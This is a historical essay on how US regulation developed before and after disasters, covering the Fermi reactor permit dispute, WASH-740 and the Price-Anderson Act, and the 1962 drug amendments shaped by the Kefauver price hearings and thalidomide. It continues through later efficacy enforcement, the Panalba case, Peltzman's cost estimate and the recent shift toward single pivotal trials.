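In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison, applied to build what became known as the Fermi reactor. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, designed to produce about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), which settled the dispute over the reactor, describes the planned containment as a football-shaped building with a two-inch steel shield. The building could withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was larger than any explosion the expert witnesses thought at all likely.

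The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, told the AEC in an internal report that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at the site "without public hazard". It also doubted that PRDC could answer its questions on the company's schedule.

The dispute became public through budget hearings in Congress that June. A congressman taunted Strauss about the slow progress of private reactors, and Strauss replied that PRDC would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. He had let slip that he expected the AEC to grant a permit, even though it was still considering the application. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisory committee's doubts to show why the AEC needed money for research. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy of the report, and the AEC refused.

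The AEC's staff were more hopeful, because PRDC had agreed to run tests on the open questions. On 2 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Harold Vance, who voted in favour. He thought the chances of resolving the questions were very good, and that waiting for the answers might delay an important programme.

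### Insurance and the 1957 accident study

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, wanted to stop the AEC from handling another application this way. He attached his reforms to a bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a severe accident might cost more than that. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant, near New York City, until the government dealt with this gap in cover. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois.

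In March 1957 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate of what such an accident might do, *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants*, usually known as WASH-740 or the Brookhaven Report. Its subtitle described the accidents as "theoretically possible but highly improbable". The study assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, twice the output in McCullough and colleagues' example. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaigners' periodical, the hypothetical plant was 30 miles upwind of a major city. The AEC estimated that, at worst, an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000, cause $7 billion of property damage and contaminate up to 150,000 square miles.

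The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* describes the study's accident scenario as the maximum credible accident, but the study's subtitle suggests an accident beyond what reviewers expected a plant to face. The page also notes that the study did not properly calculate probability. The AEC judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely but had little operating experience from which to estimate its probability.

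In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $500 million of government cover beyond the $60 million available from private insurers. The AEC had at first opposed setting a figure because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The private and government cover together equalled 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case, though Congress could vote to provide more.

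The study probably strengthened the case for the law but did not create it. The U.S. Supreme Court cites congressional hearings on indemnity from 1956, the year before the study came out. The companies wanted protection because private insurance was limited, which they knew without an estimate of deaths.

Anderson's reforms passed in the same Act as the insurance. They made the advisory committee a permanent statutory body, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them rather than endanger the rest of the bill. These changes were the first substantial tightening of reactor licensing. They followed a dispute over secrecy and passed because the industry needed insurance.

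### The Supreme Court's ruling

Three trade unions challenged the Fermi permit. The AEC held long hearings in 1957 and confirmed the permit in 1959, but conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant release of radioactivity. In 1960 a federal appeals court set the permit aside. It held that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before allowing construction as before allowing operation.

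The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961. Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. The AEC had to make a finding about safe operation before it issued a permit, but that finding could be provisional, because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction. PRDC was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider PRDC's spending when deciding on an operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each one.

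Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. Douglas wrote that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. He called the AEC's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, but he withdrew his amendment when the senator managing the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent.

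The majority took that exchange to be about hearings, not about how certain the AEC had to be. The industry's own complaints gave the majority some support. Company witnesses in 1954 had objected that they might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, and Congress had left the clause unchanged. The majority probably had the better reading of the statute, but Douglas's point about momentum doesn't depend on what Congress meant. Requiring commissioners to ignore an investment doesn't stop them from wanting the project to succeed, and Strauss had planned to attend the ground-breaking before his agency voted.

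### Why Congress did not wait for a disaster

The government's earlier monopoly best explains why reactor licensing came before any major accident. The 1938 drug bill restricted an existing business, and drug makers could have kept selling as before if it had failed. Private reactors, however, would have stayed illegal without a bill in 1954, so companies had good reason to accept licensing. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that heavy regulation was probably "inevitable", and asked above all for clear rules.

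Military secrecy helps to explain the monopoly, and it also shaped the 1954 Act, in which Congress kept the fuel in government ownership and told the AEC to ensure that no user could build a bomb with it. But this doesn't explain why the AEC reviewed reactors for accident risk. The AEC also wasn't especially strict about the fuel. Harold Price, who led the drafting of its regulations, dropped detailed accounting rules, arguing that companies would guard material "more valuable than gold" out of self-interest.

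The effect of the bomb is harder to judge. Hiroshima had shown what nuclear energy could do to a city, and the people who reviewed reactors had that scale of harm in mind. In Birkland's terms, the bombing was an event that revealed possible future harm, although it was a deliberate attack with a weapon. But there is little sign that public fear of reactors drove the law. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, cites a poll from February 1956 in which 69 per cent of people said they would have "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. Fallout from weapons tests made radiation a lasting public issue, but only from the mid-1950s.

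The industry's need for insurance became urgent too late to explain the 1954 licensing requirement, though it largely explains the 1957 Act. Its need for public trust mattered throughout. Supporters of nuclear power knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry or set it back for years, so they had their own reasons to want safety reviews. They also feared that strict rules would drive investors away. Congress could act without a disaster partly because it asked for so little at the start. The 1954 Act called for minimum regulation, and the AEC let companies begin building before they had answered the hardest questions.

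### What licensing left untested

Some of those questions, as Walker and Wellock list them, were basic: how radiation affects reactor materials, how durable steel and other metals are under stress, how water and uranium react, and what measures are needed to limit exposure after a large accident. The AEC's experimental reactors had a good safety record but offered little definite guidance on any of these.

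Raising the power in stages could reveal faults in normal operation, but not how a plant would behave in the accidents that worried the reviewers. Nobody had tested whether the containment would hold by melting a full-sized core. Engineers also had very little experimental evidence on emergency cooling, which is meant to keep the core from melting if the ordinary coolant escapes. The AEC began planning a reactor for such experiments in the early 1960s, but the project was repeatedly delayed.

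Reviewers who assess safety on paper by concentrating on the worst accident they find plausible may pay too little attention to smaller, more likely ones. Their choice of accident also depends on judgement. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, criticised this approach as arbitrary in 1967, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Farmer proposed studying a range of possible accidents, estimating the probability and consequences of each, and permitting large releases of radioactivity only where they were very unlikely.

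## 1959 to 1962: thalidomide and a drug bill that was about prices

In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs were effective, in addition to the proof of safety it had required since 1938. The bill's author had written it mainly to make drugs cheaper, more than a year before thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, became a national story in the United States. Popular accounts still usually credit thalidomide for the change.

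### Hearings on drug prices

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, was investigating industries in which he thought a few large firms set prices without much competition. After steel, he turned to prescription drugs in 1959. He found that American drug prices were 1.8 to 3 times those elsewhere, and he blamed patents (Wilkening 2021). Many countries granted patents only on the process for making a drug, while the United States granted them on the molecule itself. American companies could also patent new combinations of existing drugs, and small changes to a molecule that made no difference to how the drug worked.

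The question of whether drugs worked came up almost by accident. A former drug company executive complained to the subcommittee about misleading advertising, then added that some of the products were useless anyway. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, gives an example of misleading advertising in which a company promoted its nitroglycerin with a medical journal article that praised a different dosage form of the drug.

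Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which by then housed the FDA, had their own proposals for changing the drug law. The National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), an interview with the lawyer who drafted the department's drug bills, describes a draft that the Secretary, Arthur Flemming, sent to Congress on 1 July 1960. It would have widened factory inspections, made companies report the side effects of new drugs, and required adequate manufacturing controls and government certification of every batch of antibiotics. Flemming left out proof of effectiveness because finishing that part would have delayed the draft by a few days.

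Ellenbogen insisted that the department would have made these proposals without Kefauver. His interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, thought the hearings had made the department move faster. Ellenbogen's memo from the time, which called the draft a "crash" job, supports McFadyen on the timing. Either way, officials had drafted several of the later law's main clauses two years before the scandal.

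### The 1961 bill and its decline

Kefauver introduced his bill, S. 1552, on 12 April 1961. According to the Congressional Record (1961), its purpose was to "amend and supplement the antitrust laws" on the manufacture and distribution of drugs. Its main clauses, as summarised in the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly's *Drug Industry Antitrust Act* (1961), the record of the first hearings on the bill, would require drug companies to hold a federal licence, the FDA to certify that new drugs were effective, and advertisements to doctors to carry warnings. The bill would also limit the exclusive rights that came with a drug patent.

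Under another clause, the Secretary would judge whether a modified molecule or a new combination had any therapeutic benefit, and in the bill's early form his finding was conclusive. Kefauver also wanted simpler generic names, printed as large as the brand name. The clauses on names and licences presumably served the same aim as the patent clauses, since doctors would be more willing to prescribe a cheap unbranded drug if it had a usable name and the government had checked its maker.

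Drug companies, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it at first. The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly spent six days in October and November 1961 on the patent provisions alone.

The patent clauses then became weaker. By the time President Kennedy sent Congress his recommendations on the bill, the Secretary's finding on modified drugs had become an advisory opinion to the Patent Office. Senator James Eastland, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, called private meetings to negotiate a new version of the bill. He did not invite Kefauver, although the department had asked him to. Kefauver found out at a closed session of the committee. He "just blew up", recalled Ellenbogen, who was there, and went to the Senate floor to denounce his colleagues.

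By the summer of 1962, Kefauver had lost control of his bill. McFadyen thought that without thalidomide Congress would probably have passed no drug law. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, says that the original bill lacked enough support in the Senate. But a narrower law might well have passed a year or two later, because the department still wanted most of the safety clauses and Kennedy had endorsed several of its proposals in a message on consumer protection in March 1962.

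### Thalidomide at the FDA

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957, though Swann gives the year as 1956. An overdose seemed almost impossible, which was a great advantage over barbiturates. West Germans could buy it without a prescription (Warsh 2018). It also relieved nausea, so many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a scientific review, they gave doctors sample packets to hand out to pregnant patients.

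On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there on 1 August. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner. The agency then had about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of whom worked half-time.

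If the FDA did nothing for sixty days, Merrell could start selling. Kelsey remembered that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and she understood that a drug had once gone through because somebody forgot. A reviewer could keep a drug from clearing automatically by telling the company that its application was incomplete and listing what was missing. The company could then send more material, which the FDA had another sixty days to review.

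Three people reviewed the application, and all found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of German papers. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good but questioned how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. If they had absorbed little, large doses could look harmless. Kelsey objected to the human evidence, which consisted of about 30 doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The application also lacked adequate data on long-term use. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had put little effort into it because the drug was already so successful in Europe.

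Merrell sent more information, and the reviewers again found it deficient. In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey saw a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor, Leslie Florence. He reported that some of his patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that might be permanent, after taking thalidomide for a long time. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to Joseph Murray, her contact at Merrell, that the company had apparently known about nerve damage and had not disclosed it candidly. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes her recollection that Murray found her letter "slightly libelous".

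Merrell complained to Kelsey's superior and threatened to go to the Commissioner, but her superiors backed her. Kelsey had studied how drugs cross the placenta during the Second World War, so the reports of nerve damage also led her to ask for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. This was a precaution, since nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects.

Doctors in several countries were by then seeing clusters of babies with phocomelia, a very rare condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are stunted or missing. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced the cause. In reply to his first questionnaires, about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, half did. Lenz reported his suspicion to Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 and to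 a meeting of paediatricians five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion.

Grünenthal took the drug off the German market that month, and Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. Swann reports that 8,000 to 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects, while Tantibanchachai reports more than 10,000. Neither figure includes stillbirths.

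### The American trial

Thalidomide had reached American patients anyway. A company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator if it was labeled for investigational use. Merrell had used this exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to as many as 20,000 patients. The FDA had believed the trial involved a few dozen doctors.

Tantibanchachai says at least 207 of these patients were pregnant, while Swann says more than 600 were. The law did not require the doctors to record who received the tablets, which may explain part of the gap. The FDA identified 17 American babies with defects linked to thalidomide. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to the trial. Swann attributes only about ten to it and says the parents of the rest had brought the drug from abroad.

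### From the newspapers to the statute

News of the birth defects did not revive Kefauver's bill at first. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, saw affected babies in Europe and described them to Kelsey and a colleague in April 1962, and then to Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press carried reports, but few other journalists followed up.

Kefauver and his staff then gave the story of Kelsey's resistance to the Washington Post, which published it on its front page in July. Other newspapers picked it up at once. In August Kennedy told a press conference that Americans might still have the drug in their medicine cabinets.

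In Birkland's terms, the episode was a near miss for the United States, though it was a catastrophe elsewhere. It shows how much a focusing event can depend on who presents it. The main facts about the birth defects were public by the spring. The July story probably drew more attention because it had an American heroine and a narrow escape, and it appeared when it did because a senator wanted to revive a stalled bill.

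Congress then moved quickly. On 21 August, the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Drug Industry Act of 1962* (1962) reported further amendments to the bill. The Senate passed the bill unanimously. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a newspaper article, reports that senators added a power to require animal tests before human trials and defeated Kefauver's last attempt to add a clause lowering prices. Both chambers approved the final text unanimously in early October, and Kennedy signed it on the 10th. The bill had lost the word "antitrust" from its title along the way, and Time that month quoted Kefauver as saying, "Few bills have had so varied a legislative history."

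### What the amendments required

U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) changed the 1938 law in these ways:

- The FDA had to refuse a new drug if there was no "substantial evidence" that it would have the effect claimed on its label. The Act defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in patients, by qualified experts. The results had to be good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug worked.
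- A company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, which ended default clearance.
- The government could attach conditions to human trials. It could demand reports of earlier tests, including tests on animals, before a trial began. It could also require doctors to sign an agreement to supervise their patients and not pass the drug on, and require companies to keep records and report results.
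- Doctors running trials had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent. They could skip this if they thought it "not feasible" or against the patient's interests.
- A drug counted as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", so the FDA could act on poor methods without proving that a particular batch was bad.
- Advertisements for prescription drugs had to summarise side effects, effectiveness and the conditions in which patients should not take the drug. The FDA took over the policing of these advertisements from the Federal Trade Commission.
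- Companies had to report what they learned about a drug after approval, and the Secretary could suspend approval at once if there was an imminent hazard to public health.

After two years, the effectiveness rule also applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938, which left the agency with a large backlog to review. The Act gave inspectors access to many more company records on prescription drugs, but it expressly excluded price data.

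### Which clauses came from the scandal

The FDA's anniversary articles give slightly different accounts of where these clauses came from. *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says that after thalidomide the bill gained provisions the agency had drafted specifically to prevent such a disaster. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* says that Kefauver's bill lost its price controls, kept many of its other parts and gained some new clauses. The second account fits the earlier drafts better.

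| Clause | Origin | In the 1962 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of effectiveness | Discussed in the 1960 hearings; in the 1961 bill | Required |
| Manufacturing controls, wider inspection, reports of side effects | The department's 1960 draft | Required |
| Warnings in advertisements | The 1961 bill | Required |
| Prominent generic names | Kefauver's proposal | Required, at half the size of the brand name |
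| Animal tests before human trials | Added in the Senate after the scandal | The government may require them |
| Patient consent | Probably added after the scandal | Required, with exceptions |
| Licences for drug companies | The 1961 bill | Replaced by registration |
| Limits on patent rights | The 1961 bill | Dropped |

It is harder to tell whether the scandal produced two of the clauses, the rules on drug trials and the end of automatic clearance. Swann says that Kefauver's original bill already gave the FDA more control over trials, so the scandal may have strengthened those rules without originating them. The end of automatic clearance appears in neither the department's 1960 draft nor the subcommittee's summary of the 1961 bill. But the 1961 bill would have required the FDA to certify every new drug as effective, and it is difficult to see how a drug could have earned that certificate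 just because the FDA had not objected to it.

Thalidomide got the bill passed and added to its rules on trials, but the requirement the Act is best known for came from the price hearings. Thalidomide did more than the elixir deaths of 1937 to get a law through Congress and less to shape its contents, since the 1937 deaths produced a new clause in a bill that was already likely to pass in some form.

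### The mismatch

Thalidomide harmed fetuses, but the main change in the law was a new standard of effectiveness. Thalidomide worked as a sedative and against nausea, so an honest company could have met that standard with it. The standard might have helped indirectly, because Merrell's testimonials would have failed it and proper trials take time. But Kelsey had already rejected those testimonials under the 1938 law as inadequate evidence of safety.

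That older safety review kept thalidomide off the American market, so the case does not easily show that the law was too weak. It is not strong evidence that the law was adequate either, because Kelsey blocked the drug over poor evidence and nerve damage, and the discovery in Germany came while she was still waiting for better data. If Merrell had filed careful studies in September 1960, the drug could have been on sale months before Lenz spoke out. According to Tantibanchachai, Taussig was convinced that the American system would have let thalidomide through. Ending automatic clearance meant that a drug could no longer be cleared because a reviewer missed a deadline, but Kelsey had not missed any.

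The power to require animal tests looks more relevant. Kelsey described the usual studies as finding the dose that killed half the animals and the effects of long-term use. Neither kind of study was designed to show harm to a fetus. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that even tests in pregnant animals would have failed, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory species. A test would have worked only in a species that reacts to thalidomide as humans do, and in 1960 nobody could have known which species to choose. The new clauses on testing did not mention pregnancy or name any species, so they left the FDA to decide which tests to require.

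Defenders of the 1962 Act can reply that it should be judged against what happened in the United States, where thalidomide was never on sale. Most of the American cases came from Merrell's trial, and the Act directly regulated such trials. With records and reports, the FDA would have known that the trial involved more than a thousand doctors, not a few dozen. It would also have been much easier to trace the tablets and warn the patients once the news came from Germany. Some pregnant women might have refused the sleeping pill if they had known it was experimental.

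This is a good reply, but the rules would probably have reduced the harm rather than prevented it. The damage happened early in pregnancy, so any warning from Germany would have come too late for many of these women. The consent rule let a doctor give the drug without asking if he thought asking was not feasible or not in the patient's interest, and a doctor who believed thalidomide was harmless could easily have thought so. No rule about American trials could have protected the seven or so babies whose parents had brought the drug from abroad.

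## After 1962: how proof of efficacy was enforced, and what it cost

The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Congress did not explain what made an investigation adequate or how many a company needed. The FDA and the courts had settled what counted as adequate by 1973, mostly in disputes over drugs already on sale. In 2026, the FDA was still revising how many investigations it required.

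### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

The FDA had too few doctors to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) describes how 180 specialists in 30 panels judged the efficacy of between 3,000 and 4,000 drugs. They used the companies' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature.

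The panels graded each claim separately, because a drug may work for one disease and not for another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* sets out six grades. Four were "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective". A fifth, "effective, but", was for drugs that worked but raised reservations among the panel. The last, "ineffective as a fixed combination", was for products that combined several drugs without good evidence that each one contributed.

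According to the Supreme Court's later summary, the companies had made more than 16,500 claims, and the panels found no substantial evidence for 70 per cent of them. They found only 434 drugs effective for every use on their labels. Many of the failed claims may have been true, since often nobody had tested them properly. The panel on heart drugs found no well-designed controlled trials in several categories.

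The FDA was slow to act on the grades. In 1972, in a suit by the American Public Health Association, a federal court ordered it to finish within four years. By 1984, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an online encyclopedia, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. About 30 per cent of the products had therefore failed, far below the share of claims that had failed. A product could stay on the market if its maker dropped the failed claims and kept one that had passed, and companies had time to supply better evidence for claims with middle grades.

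### Panalba

Panalba, made by the Upjohn Company, became the test of whether the FDA could take a popular drug off the market for not working as claimed. The drug, on sale since 1957, combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in fixed proportions. The thirty experts on the Academy's antibiotic panels unanimously judged such mixtures ineffective as combinations, because none worked better than its ingredients used separately.

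Novobiocin also harmed patients. Herbert Ley, the FDA commissioner, told Congress that about one patient in five would have an allergic or similar reaction to it, usually a rash. A few suffered severe liver damage or blood disorders, and Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among Panalba users.

In December 1968 the FDA announced that it planned to end Panalba's certification and gave Upjohn about five months to produce evidence. Upjohn's submissions included letters from doctors who liked the drug. In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched the company's files and found controlled studies, from 1960 and earlier, that Upjohn had sponsored but never submitted. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, describes several of them. In a double-blind study of 50 pneumonia patients, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Other studies found that Panalba left less of each antibiotic in patients' blood than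 taking them separately did. Upjohn said the studies supported no valid conclusions.

Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, intervened on the company's side late in the dispute, without success. The American Medical Association's Council on Drugs had called fixed combinations "irrational" for at least a dozen years, but the association's journal kept running advertisements for them and refused to print a warning signed by all five panel chairmen. According to Mintz, the association got almost half its income from drug advertising in the journal. The New England Journal of Medicine published the warning instead.

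In court, the companies and the FDA argued mainly about hearings. Upjohn wanted a full evidentiary hearing and wanted to keep selling Panalba until it was over. The company's seven combination products brought in more than $30 million a year. The FDA replied that a company had to produce adequate, well-controlled studies before it could demand a hearing. If every company with a failed drug could get a long hearing, the FDA might never finish the review.

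In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the FDA. Upjohn pointed out that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba and that patients had taken some 750 million doses. The judges held that commercial success and acceptance by doctors alone were not substantial evidence. They also examined the 54 documents Upjohn offered as proof, found that many were testimonials, and agreed with the FDA that the documents did not meet the standard.

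### The 1970 rules and the Hynson decision

On the day it published its final order on Panalba, in September 1969, the FDA also published rules defining an adequate and well-controlled study. A federal court in Delaware struck them down the following January because the agency had not invited comments first. The FDA then did so, and issued the rules again in May 1970. A study had to have:

- a clear statement of its purpose;
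- a way of choosing suitable patients and assigning them to groups that kept bias to a minimum;
- a described method of observing and recording results, with steps to reduce bias among patients and observers;
- a comparison with a control, which could be a placebo, no treatment, an established treatment or records of earlier patients;
- an account of the statistical analysis.

The FDA would not consider isolated case reports or doctors' general experience.

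Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, a small Baltimore company that sold Lutrexin for premature labour and menstrual pain, took the question to the Supreme Court. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) records that the Academy had rated Lutrexin "possibly effective" but found the supporting documentation inadequate. The appeals court held that the FDA could not withdraw approval without a hearing.

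In June 1973, the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's definition of a proper study and held that the agency could refuse a hearing when a company's submission plainly contained no such study. But it agreed that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing. In companion cases, the Court confirmed that the FDA could itself decide which products counted as new drugs, so companies could not avoid the review by asking a trial judge to exempt them.

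### Why the randomised trial became the usual proof

Neither the statute nor the 1970 rules required a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. The rules even allowed comparison with past patients. But the FDA's draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains that any study must separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation".

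Random assignment deals with much of this at once. Patients in the two groups will differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody has measured. Statisticians can therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. If the patients do not know which treatment they are getting, the placebo effect should be about equal in both groups. If the doctors do not know either, their hopes cannot bias the results.

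Randomisation was not compulsory, but it was the safest choice for a company. With other designs, the company had to argue that its groups were comparable, and the FDA could reject that argument after the company had paid for the study. Using records of past patients as the comparison was convincing only when the disease ran a very predictable course. The 1962 law gave companies a strong reason to pay for randomised trials, but the method already existed. British researchers had used it to test streptomycin for tuberculosis in the late 1940s, and the FDA traces the idea of a "well-controlled" trial to reformers early in the twentieth century.

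The FDA also read the plural "investigations" as a demand for at least two trials. AMR.Solutions' *FDA Substantial Effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026), a newsletter by a drug developer, calls this the original idea of the law. A second trial also makes it less likely that a drug passes by chance. By the usual standard, an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of doing so in two independent trials.

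### Tests for harm to the fetus

None of this would have revealed the harm thalidomide did to fetuses. The FDA addressed that harm directly in 1966, when it issued guidelines for reproduction studies in animals. The studies had three parts: fertility and early pregnancy, the period when organs form, and late pregnancy and nursing. For the second part, companies usually dosed pregnant animals of two species, a rodent and the rabbit, and examined the fetuses for malformations.

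The 1966 tests would probably have caught thalidomide because they included rabbits. Rats and mice did not react to the drug, but researchers at its British distributor had produced limb defects in rabbits in 1962. Rabbits need much larger doses than people do. The tests could still miss a drug that harms human fetuses but neither test species.

The FDA might not have needed the 1962 amendments to ask for these studies, since the 1938 law already let it reject a drug for inadequate tests. By then, however, scientists had learned that a sedative could deform a fetus without obviously harming the mother, and they had an animal in which to test for this. In 1966, officials corrected much of the mismatch with a guideline.

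The fear of another thalidomide also affected who took part in drug trials. In 1977, FDA guidelines advised companies to leave women who could become pregnant out of the earliest trials (reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, 1979). This protected fetuses, but companies learned less about how drugs affected women. The FDA dropped the advice in 1993.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

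In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the amendments, in the *Journal of Political Economy*. He modelled how many new drugs companies introduced each year before 1962, based on the size of the drug market in preceding years, then used the model to estimate how many they would have introduced afterwards under the old law. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm (2020)*, a page critical of the FDA, reports that the model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, close to the earlier average of 40, while the actual number was about 16.

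The fall could be good news if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that doctors and patients had wasted money on ineffective new drugs before 1962. If they had, he reasoned, sales of many new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. He found little sign of this and concluded that the waste had been small. After weighing the small saving from less waste against the value of the missing drugs, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug spending.

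Critics have questioned Peltzman's baseline. The number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, so a model fitted to the 1950s may have predicted too many for the 1960s. Introductions also fell in other countries, perhaps because chemists had already found the easier drugs. And thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Peltzman compared one country before and after a single date, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the 1962 law from these other causes.

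Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* uses the FDA's records to show that reviewers were already weighing efficacy in the 1950s, because they could not judge whether a drug's risks were acceptable without knowing its benefits. They could delay a drug by asking for more data, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If so, Peltzman's "before" period already included some efficacy review, and 1962 was a less abrupt change than his design assumes. This weakens his case against the statute, but it does not show that efficacy review did little harm. If earlier review had already held back some drugs, the total harm from efficacy review before and after 1962 could be even greater than he thought.

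His estimate of the benefits seems weaker still. He treats continued sales as a sign that a drug works, but doctors prescribed Panalba for 12 years although its second ingredient added risk and had no demonstrated benefit. An individual doctor has no control group, and most of the patients would have recovered anyway. The Academy also found that 70 per cent of claims lacked substantial evidence. Even allowing for claims that were true but untested, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market had been removing bad drugs efficiently.

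In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked for a better comparison in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until the 1970s. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They attributed much of the gap to regulation, which they estimated had roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. This supports Peltzman's claim that the amendments had a real cost, but Britain's decline suggests that a large part of the American decline had other causes. Britain is an imperfect control, though, because it tightened its own safety review after thalidomide.

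In 1994 David Dranove and David Meltzer found that more important drugs reached the American market faster than less important ones. A simple count of missing drugs may therefore overstate the loss to patients. But trials were a heavy burden for drugs with few potential buyers, because they are expensive even when the market is small. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which companies had little reason to develop, to the years after the amendments. Congress responded in 1983 by offering tax credits and exclusive marketing rights for rare-disease drugs.

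The amendments probably reduced the number of new drugs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the net harm. That would require knowing how many of the missing drugs would have worked, which nobody can find out without the trials.

### From two trials to one

In 1997, Congress relaxed the standard by allowing the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease or data on how the drug acts in the body. But in draft guidance from 2019, the FDA still described the law as generally requiring at least two trials, "each convincing on its own".

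In 2025 the FDA still expected two pivotal trials (the main trials meant to prove that a drug works) in principle, but it was already often accepting one. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

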